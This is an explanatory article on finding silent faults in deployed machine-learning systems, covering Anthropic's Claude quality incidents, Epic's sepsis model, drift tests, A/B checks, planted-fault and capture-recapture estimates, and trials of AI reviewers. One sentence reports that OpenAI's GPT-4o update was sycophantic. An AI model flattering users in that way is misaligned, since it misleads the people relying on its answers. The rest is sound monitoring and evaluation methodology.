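Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the infrastructure that serves the models.

On 5 August, the software began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

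The second bug came from a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from new code for choosing the next token, which exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made the program discard the most probable token. An older workaround had hidden this fault, but Anthropic had removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause.

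Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

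An average can hide such a bug. Suppose the wrong servers lower accuracy from 80% to 60%. If they handle 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 points, well below the standard deviation of about 1.3 points for a score on 1,000 questions. If they handle 16%, it falls by 3.2 points. That is easier to detect, but only if the test questions go through the same routing as users' requests.

Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, added tests for unexpected characters and replaced a faulty method of choosing tokens. Its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so it planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening those rules.

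### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, users again complained that Claude had gotten worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the decline to three changes.

The first was Anthropic's deliberate choice, on 4 March, to lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort had slightly reduced ability and greatly shortened delays for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and most of them kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The evaluations could not measure how much users would mind the loss of ability.

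The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. Anthropic meant the change to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

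The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately reversed the change.

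| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal | Days between | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unlikely characters appeared | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Not published |
| The most probable token disappeared | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 | Not published |
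| Default effort was too low | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Not published |
| The program kept deleting reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Not published |
| Length limits hurt coding | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Not published |

Anthropic credits the discovery to users who sent feedback through the program or posted reproducible examples online. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

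Outsiders know about these cases because users complained and Anthropic published what it found. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Complaints are most useful for finding faults when users can judge the answers, as a programmer can when code fails. A similar fault in a medical risk score might go unnoticed and so never reach an incident database.

### Who finds the incidents

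Sidhu and colleagues cite the figure of 38.3% for incidents that people reported from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in the company's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
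|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI both missed more incidents and raised more false alarms. This may be partly because the services were new, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Chen and colleagues also read a set of severe incidents in detail. In 14.5% of these, the service returned a bad result without an error, or a content filter malfunctioned. Users often found such incidents. Monitors probably catch less than 61.7% of all faults, since the database leaves out those that nobody noticed.

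*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines one small system, a personal assistant that Wu operates. Wu documented 22 silent incidents in eight weeks, each lasting between 13 hours and 60 days. Someone reading the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of them, while most of the system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing. In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the assistant's source material. A language model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened.

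The 70% does not carry over to other systems, because Wu included only incidents that had gone through a silent phase and classified them together with Claude, which had helped build the system. The more useful finding is that reading the output as a user for half an hour a week kept revealing more problems than the automated checks did. Wu's review of the first 15 incidents found that the checks already in place could not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13.

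### A sepsis alarm that hospitals could not easily judge

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use medical-record software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it.

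One study evaluated Epic's sepsis model using the scores it had produced during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. Based on a clinical definition of sepsis and only the scores from before its onset, the model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays (6,971). Only 843 of these stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, two thirds of the total.

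University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic developed the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The target was therefore sepsis that clinicians had recognised, dated to when they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which could reveal that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

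A hospital using the tool would have seen no error. Scores arrived on schedule, stayed within their normal range and triggered alerts, and many patients with alerts had sepsis. Even comparing the scores with diagnoses could have reassured the hospital. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a test of the model on 77,000 adults in which researchers varied which predictions they counted.

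| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The first figure, though excellent, overstates how useful the model is because it counts correct flags for patients whom doctors were already treating. Before doctors had ordered the test, the model did little better than chance.

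Epic disputed the 2021 study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the usual local tuning. It argued that their low threshold suited a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than two thirds of the cases. It would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

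Epic's better argument was that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Those patients might have benefited, but at that threshold the model would have raised alerts in about 38 hospital stays for every such patient it flagged.

Later studies of the first version mostly found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. The paper gives two counts of sepsis cases within six hours of an alert, 550 and 1,126, so its exact rates should be treated with caution.

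Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC fell slightly when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis. The new version's results excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because Epic advises against using the score in the first hour without a blood count. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

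### Drift tests and accuracy estimates without labels

Since true outcomes are scarce, many teams rely on signals that don't need them. A drift test compares recent inputs or predictions with those from an earlier period and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It can detect a change of units or a new kind of customer, but it can't show whether the model's answers have become worse. It would not have helped with the sepsis model, because that model's problem was there from the start.

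Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself. The simplest one averages the model's confidence in its answers. If the average is 90%, the team assumes that 90% of the answers are right. This works only if the model's confidence still matches its accuracy on new data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy without labels works in every situation. The team knows the new inputs and how the old inputs related to their answers. To calculate the new accuracy from these, it must also assume something about what changed, because they don't by themselves determine how the new inputs relate to their answers.

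In a made-up example, 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have flu. A model flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 others, so it is 88% accurate. A month later it flags 600 of 1,000 new patients. The table shows three explanations.

| What changed | Patients with flu | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More patients have flu-like symptoms, and a flagged patient is as likely as before to have flu (covariate shift) | 421 | 78% |
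| There is an outbreak, and the model flags the same shares of patients with and without flu (label shift) | 714 | 83% |
| A faulty thermometer makes the model flag more healthy patients | 200 | 52% |

All three explanations produce 600 flags, so the flags cannot show which one is right. Laboratory tests on 50 random patients probably would, because they would find about 21 cases of flu under the first explanation, 36 under the second and 10 under the third.

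Drift tests also raise false alarms. A team that tests 200 columns every day at the usual 5% level should expect about ten alarms a day when nothing has changed. If a real fault appears once in 100 days, engineers will see about 1,000 false alarms for each real one and will probably stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue.

Hospitals have the same problem. Even with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

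A stricter threshold reduces false alarms from drift tests. At a significance level of 0.025% for each column, the team would expect one false alarm every 20 days. With millions of rows, even harmless differences pass that threshold, so the team should also set a minimum size of change. It makes sense to record how often each alarm leads to a repair and remove the alarms that never do.

### Labelling a random sample of live cases

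The most direct check is to pick live cases at random every week and have a qualified person determine the right answer without seeing the model's answer first. The sample has to include cases that the model did not flag. If the Michigan researchers had reviewed only the alerts, they would have learned that 12% were right but not that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

With 200 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points, which is narrow enough to detect a fall to 80% but not to 88%. Rare faults need a different approach. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but a single bad answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

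If the team records which server and software version produced each answer, it can compare results across servers and versions. If accuracy is 60% on the faulty servers and 80% elsewhere, 100 labelled answers from each group are usually enough to detect the difference. Where privacy rules prevent staff from reading conversations, the team can send its own test questions through the live system.

### Holding back a group

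Acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right, as the hospital example from the focus groups showed. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% chance of returning to hospital within a month. Nurses call all of them, and only 200 return. The model may have been right and the calls prevented half of the expected returns, or it may have overestimated the risk and the calls prevented none.

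The hospital can distinguish between these explanations by choosing 100 of the patients at random and not calling them. If about 40 return, the model was right and the calls work. If about 20 return, the model was wrong and the calls make no difference.

A model's alerts can also change the labels used to check it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm might be counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. The stable rate is only partly reassuring, because the old model had already been raising alerts.

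Withholding the system's decisions from a comparison group is unethical if those decisions are known to help, and some teams cannot do it for the legal reasons that Leest and colleagues heard about. A new model can instead run silently before launch, with nobody seeing its predictions. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A silent run also cannot detect faults that begin after launch.

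### Running identical versions against each other

A fault in the software that runs an A/B test can by itself produce a difference between the two random groups of users. To check for this, the team runs an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the test itself.

An A/A test compares two groups of users who receive the same version of a system, so about 5% of these tests should have a p-value below 0.05. A team that runs 100 independent tests should expect about five such results, and would get 12 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. A common cause of an excess is treating repeated visits by one person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. An A/A test cannot find a fault that affects both groups equally, such as a wrong measure of success.

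A team can also compare servers by sending identical questions to every group that is supposed to run the same model. Language models choose words partly at random, so the team has to compare average scores over many questions or turn the randomness off. Running this check on live servers might have found the faults that affected only some of Claude's hardware, if the questions had triggered them.

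When two versions that should match do not, engineers still have to find out why. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Ekka* by comparing intermediate values with those from a trusted reference program, much as TTrace does for training. On a set of real silent errors that they assembled, their tool identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the developers confirmed.

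### Checking the sizes of an experiment's groups

A simpler check for an A/B test needs only the number of users in each group. If these numbers differ from the plan by more than chance would explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes this mismatch as usually a symptom of an implementation error.

Suppose a company plans an equal split of 1,000,000 users and gets 502,000 with the old version and 498,000 with the new one. The expected number in each group is 500,000. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

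χ² = (502,000 − 500,000)² / 500,000 + (498,000 − 500,000)² / 500,000 = 8 + 8 = 16.

With two groups, chance produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of experiments and a value of 16 or more in about 1 in 16,000. Something almost certainly went wrong, even though the 50.2% to 49.8% split looks fine on a chart. The same percentages among 10,000 users would give a value of 0.16, which is ordinary.

A small imbalance matters because the missing users are rarely typical. Suppose each group had 502,000 users, but the new version failed to load for 4,000 of the users assigned to it, who left before the software counted them. If 251,000 people from each group return the next week, the company calculates a return rate of 50.0% for the old version and 50.4% for the new one. With groups this large, the difference is statistically significant, so the company would adopt the new version, even though its rate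 is higher only because the users it drove away weren't counted.

Mismatches can arise when the software assigns users to groups or when it later decides whom to count. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) explains that at eBay, a user enters the analysis only after visiting the application. Engineers can easily spot a user who is in both groups, but the cause of a mismatch can be difficult to find. If they repeat the ordinary chi-square test every day, it will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so continuous checks need a test designed for repeated use.

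Microsoft reports mismatches in about 6% of its A/B tests. At LinkedIn, the figure used to be about 10% for tests that include only users who meet some condition. Both companies had spent years fixing the causes, as lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out, so less experienced teams may have higher rates. Microsoft advises against trusting the results of a test with a mismatch until engineers have found the cause.

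## Estimating what the checks have missed

If a team runs every check and finds nothing, either the system is sound or the checks can't find its faults. The result is more reassuring when the checks catch a larger share of faults. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30% chance that its training code contains a silent fault, and it runs a check that catches 90% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 4%, which is 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7). In Gwardys's tests, fitting one small batch caught only 24% of the faults. If a check with that catch rate found nothing, the chance would fall only from 30% to 25%.

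### Planting faults on purpose

A planted fault is a known error that somebody inserts to see whether a check finds it. The team puts S of them into copies of its pipelines, and reviewers search the copies without knowing where they are. If the reviewers find s planted faults and n natural ones, the estimated number of natural faults is

N = n × S / s.

For example, a team plants 20 faults, and the reviewers find 15 of them (75%) along with 30 natural faults. If they also found 75% of the natural faults, there were about 40, of which 10 remain unfound. With so few planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 51% to 91%, so the natural total could be from 33 to 59. Planting 100 faults and finding 75 would narrow that range to 36 to 46.

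Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* points out that the method assumes planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones. *A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) explains why this assumption often fails. It measures a fault's size both by how much text must change to repair it and by the share of inputs for which the program gives a wrong output. Typing a minus sign instead of a plus inside a loop can make every output wrong, while an equally small change to the text, typing > instead of ≥, may affect very few inputs.

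People who plant faults often make small edits because these are easy to manage. If the edits affect many inputs, almost any test will find them, so the measured detection rate is too high and the estimate of N is too low. Offutt and Hayes suggest running many test cases, counting how many expose each planted fault, and comparing those counts with the counts for real faults.

A wrong target is an extreme case. Every output of the support team's ticket model is correct according to its specification, so reviewers who compare code with specifications could find all 20 planted coding errors and still have no chance of finding the wrong target.

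Mixing the two kinds of fault distorts the estimate. Suppose that 28 of the 30 natural faults were coding errors and two were wrong targets, and that reviewers catch 75% of coding errors but only 10% of wrong targets. The best estimate is then about 37 coding errors and 20 wrong targets, or 57 faults instead of 40.

The team should therefore estimate each kind of fault separately, which means planting wrong targets too. One way is to take an old project where somebody eventually discovered a wrong target, restore the original design document, and give it to reviewers who don't know the history. If the reviewers find none of the planted faults of some kind, s is zero and the formula gives no estimate for that kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, expects this problem to prevent such corrections for AI reviewers for now, because his test included errors that no system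 caught.

### Comparing two audits

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture–recapture, and it also works for faults. If one auditor finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

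If one auditor finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 30. The second auditor found a third of the faults on the first auditor's list, so the 10 faults on the second list are probably about a third of the total. Together the auditors found 18 different faults, which leaves an estimated 12 unseen. Small numbers make this estimate rough too. With 3 faults in common, the estimated total would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24.

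The formula works only if the auditors work independently and every fault is equally easy to find, but some real faults are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 faults, and each auditor has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each auditor finds 18 faults, 13 of which the other also finds, so the formula gives a total of about 25. Together the auditors have found 23, so they would conclude that about 2 remain, when 17 do.

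*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared six versions of this method on inspections of requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the versions was accurate enough to use. The paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its estimates were typically 27% too low.

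Shared assumptions distort the estimate more, and adding auditors doesn't help if they all make the same assumptions. If the two auditors in the first example both assume that a closed ticket means a solved problem, neither will list a fault in that label. There could be 30 more faults of that kind and the estimate would still be 30.

Language models may not be independent auditors because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this is especially true of models that are accurate or come from the same developer. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*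 (2026) cites a finding that nine model judges from seven families counted as roughly two independent votes.

More auditors can still find more faults, because only one auditor needs to notice each fault. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. Giving auditors different evidence also helps, for instance by having one read the code while another telephones customers. But two such auditors may find no faults in common, and then the formula gives no estimate. Capture–recapture requires at least two auditors with the same scope and a record of which faults each one found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method for when the overlap is unknown, but that method is expected to be less precise.

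### When a random sample is clean

A reviewer who checks random cases and finds no faults can still put an upper limit on the fault rate. If a share p of all cases is faulty, the chance that n random cases are all free of faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. This 95% limit is approximately 3/n.

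A rate of 1% may still be too high, because a system that handles 100,000 cases a month would have 1,000 faulty ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share d of them, the limit becomes about 3/(dn), which is 2% for a reviewer who misses half the faults in a sample of 300. If the reviewer judges by the wrong standard, d is zero and the sample sets no limit. For example, a reviewer who checks only that an agent closed each of 300 of the support team's closed tickets will find no errors, although about 100 of those customers still have a problem. Adding cases with known faults to the sample is a useful test of the reviewer, especially if some of them have the correct label but fail on what the label is supposed to measure.

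### Bounds when reporting is incomplete

Estimates for a whole company usually depend on teams reporting what they found, and nobody knows how the teams that don't report differ from the others. The company can still calculate limits that hold whatever those teams would have reported. Suppose a company has 200 models and asks its teams to check each model's target. Teams report on 150 models and find 15 wrong targets. If the other 50 models all have correct targets, 15 of 200 are wrong, or 7.5%. If all 50 have wrong targets, the share is 65 of 200, or 32.5%. The true share lies between these limits, provided the reports are correct.

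The gap between the limits equals the unreported share, here 25%. Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose similar bounds for incident databases in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* and note that the interval widens as more incidents go unreported. Without extra assumptions, only more reports can narrow it. The company would probably learn more from checking a random 20 of the 50 unreported models than from rechecking the other 150.

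These limits depend on the 135 reports of a sound target being correct. If those teams only compared their models with the specification, they know no more about the target than the teams that did not reply, and the upper limit rises to 100%. If the company has tested its teams by planting wrong targets and found that they catch at least half, the 150 models contain at most about 30 wrong targets, and the upper limit is about 40%.

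Sometimes a company has only a count of reports and no list of systems. If it has 12 reports and believes that teams report between 10% and 60% of faults, it can estimate the total at between 20 and 120 faults. If it can't rule out a reporting rate near zero, it can't set an upper limit. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the range experts consider plausible spans more than two orders of magnitude. That rule is sensible inside a company too, because readers would take a single number from the middle of such a range to be more certain than it is.

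### How well reviewers find planted errors

Several recent studies planted errors in papers, code or data and measured how many of them reviewers found. Apart from Queen and colleagues' trial with eight people, nearly all of this evidence is about language models and automatic checks.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them on machine learning. The errors included changed numbers, faulty equations, misquoted sources and contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. On the machine-learning papers, the best system found 81% of the errors. Detection rates depended heavily on the instructions. The same model found 64% when given only a one-sentence request for a referee report. Detailed instructions raised a coding agent's detection rate from 34% to 73% with the same model and tools. Two smaller models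 trained specifically on reviews of machine-learning papers found under 3%.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models had found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made this one harder by deleting information as well as changing it. The best of 11 systems found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures, and no system flagged their absence. Language models did most of the scoring, and he only spot-checked it.

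*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that automatic checks and a reviewing model together stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in research code. Among eight models compared as the reviewer, those that caught the most defects also rejected the largest number of sound changes.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compares the errors caught by a model with those caught by fixed rules. One test used reports of scientific results. In 49 of them, the report disagreed with the results file or the log, and a rule that traced every number to its source caught all 49. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The rule caught none of these, but the model caught 23, usually by working out the answer from the code. In a test on data tables, the rules caught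 92 of 140 faulty tables, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112.

| Source | Reviewer | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine-learning papers | Best of 11 systems | 81% of 180 | 13% of its objections to the original papers |
| Litvak, psychology papers | Best of 11 systems | 71 of 100 | Not measured |
| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, research code | Eight models, one at a time | 31 to 46 of 47 | 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes |
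| Dong, results wrong in all files | Tracing rule | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 clean reports |
| Dong, results wrong in all files | Model | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 clean reports |
| Dong, data tables | Rules | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 clean tables |
| Dong, data tables | Model | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 clean tables |

The false-alarm figures are not directly comparable, because Zubeldia and colleagues counted the share of objections that were false, while the others counted the share of sound items that a reviewer rejected. Dong read the model's 12 objections to reports he had meant to be clean and found that 8 identified real mistakes he had made in building the test. Anyone who measures false alarms therefore has to read each objection before counting it as false.

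These tests probably overstate how many natural faults the reviewers would find. Dong also used 110 model-written programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Their faults were natural, and hard to find because they had already survived some testing. The auditing model caught 11% of them in one reading and 30% in eight, but the eight readings also flagged 16% of correct programs. Adding one sentence to the auditor's rules, telling it to look for what the visible tests don't cover, raised detection by 31 percentage points and false alarms by 21. Dong also cites a 2025 study in which no model found more than 21.1% of serious errors in real manuscripts, though newer models may do better.

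None of the tests measures how well reviewers find a wrong target. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that a reader can locate and settle objectively, and left out missing controls and unsuitable experiments. The closest test used 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the target column, so that every value was plausible but belonged to another row. The model caught none of them. Three auditing models also missed the faults in 57 of Dong's programs on every reading. Two models he used as raters judged that the written specification for 44 of these did not settle what the program should do. Unclear specifications are a plausible explanation for those misses, though no person checked the ratings.

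### Choosing which checks to run

The best-known checklist for machine-learning pipelines is *The ML Test Score* by Breck and colleagues at Google (2017). It lists 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team can't make up for missing monitoring with more tests of its data.

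One of the 28 tests checks whether the metric used in development moves with the system's real effect on users. This test could expose a wrong target, but it counts no more than any other test in its group. The score also measures only whether a team runs its tests, so a team could automate all 28 and still not know what share of planted faults they catch.

Bank regulators put more weight on who does the checking. In *Model risk management principles for banks*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) expects validation to provide ongoing, independent challenge to how a bank develops and uses its models. Independent staff are less likely to be defending their own work, but they can still inherit the developers' idea of the goal. Before they see the label, validators should read about the decision the model supports and write down what they would measure. If their answer differs from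 the label, they should discuss the difference with the developers.

Teams can't run every check, so they have to rank them. The value of a new check is roughly the chance of a fault, multiplied by the share of such faults that existing checks miss, the share of those missed faults that the new check would find, and the loss if the fault stays. The table uses invented figures to apply this to two checks the support team might add.

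| | More tests of the training code | Calls to 50 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fault it looks for | Coding error | Wrong target |
| Chance of the fault | 30% | 10% |
| Share that existing checks miss | 10% | 100% |
| Share of those that this check finds | 80% | 90% |
| Loss if the fault stays | 20 days of work | 200 days of work |
| **Expected saving** | **0.5 days** | **18 days** |
| Cost of the check | 1 day | 3 days |

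Coding errors are three times as likely here, but other tests already catch most of them. The calls would be worth making even if the chance of a wrong target were only 2%. The figures will always be partly guesses, but planted faults can improve those in the third and fourth rows. A check's value depends on how many faults it catches that the others miss. In Dong's test, the model caught 65 faulty data tables, but the rules had already caught 45 of them, so the model added 20.

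Very quick checks, such as confirming that parameters change, are worth running whatever their rank. The ranking matters for checks that take days. Teams tend to postpone these, but they are often the only checks that can expose a wrong target.

### Keeping a record

When a check finds a silent fault, the team should record it even if nobody outside noticed any harm. The record should begin with what the team believed, since there was no outage to start from as there is in an ordinary post-mortem. Here is how the support team might fill one in.

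| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the team believed | When an agent closes a ticket, the customer's problem is solved |
| Which check contradicted it | Calls to 50 random customers with closed tickets, of whom 17 still had the problem |
| How long the fault had lasted | 190 days, from the first model on 3 March to the calls on 9 September |
| Which past results it affects | Every accuracy figure since March, the choice between two models in June, and the decision about which tickets went to senior colleagues |
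| Which checks found nothing | Column checks, training loss, accuracy on held-out tickets, drift alarms |

The duration should run from the start of the fault, not from the day somebody first suspected it. Listing the affected results is tedious, but without a list people will keep quoting the old accuracy figures and comparing new models with them. In this case the team would have to repeat the June comparison, because the model that predicted closure better may have predicted solutions worse.

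Teams are most likely to leave out the last field. After 20 records, it would show which checks had missed real faults, and how often. It can also show that a check has never caught anything the others missed, which is a good reason to plant some faults and see whether that check still works. It can't give a check's true detection rate, because the records include only faults that were eventually found.

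Checks that find nothing wrong need an entry too. "Target checked, no problems" is of little use a year later. A more useful entry is "Two nurses who had not seen the scores examined 300 random patients for high need, found no missed cases, and recognised 9 of 10 planted ones." From this, a later reader can calculate an upper limit of about 1.1% on the rate of missed cases and decide whether it is low enough.
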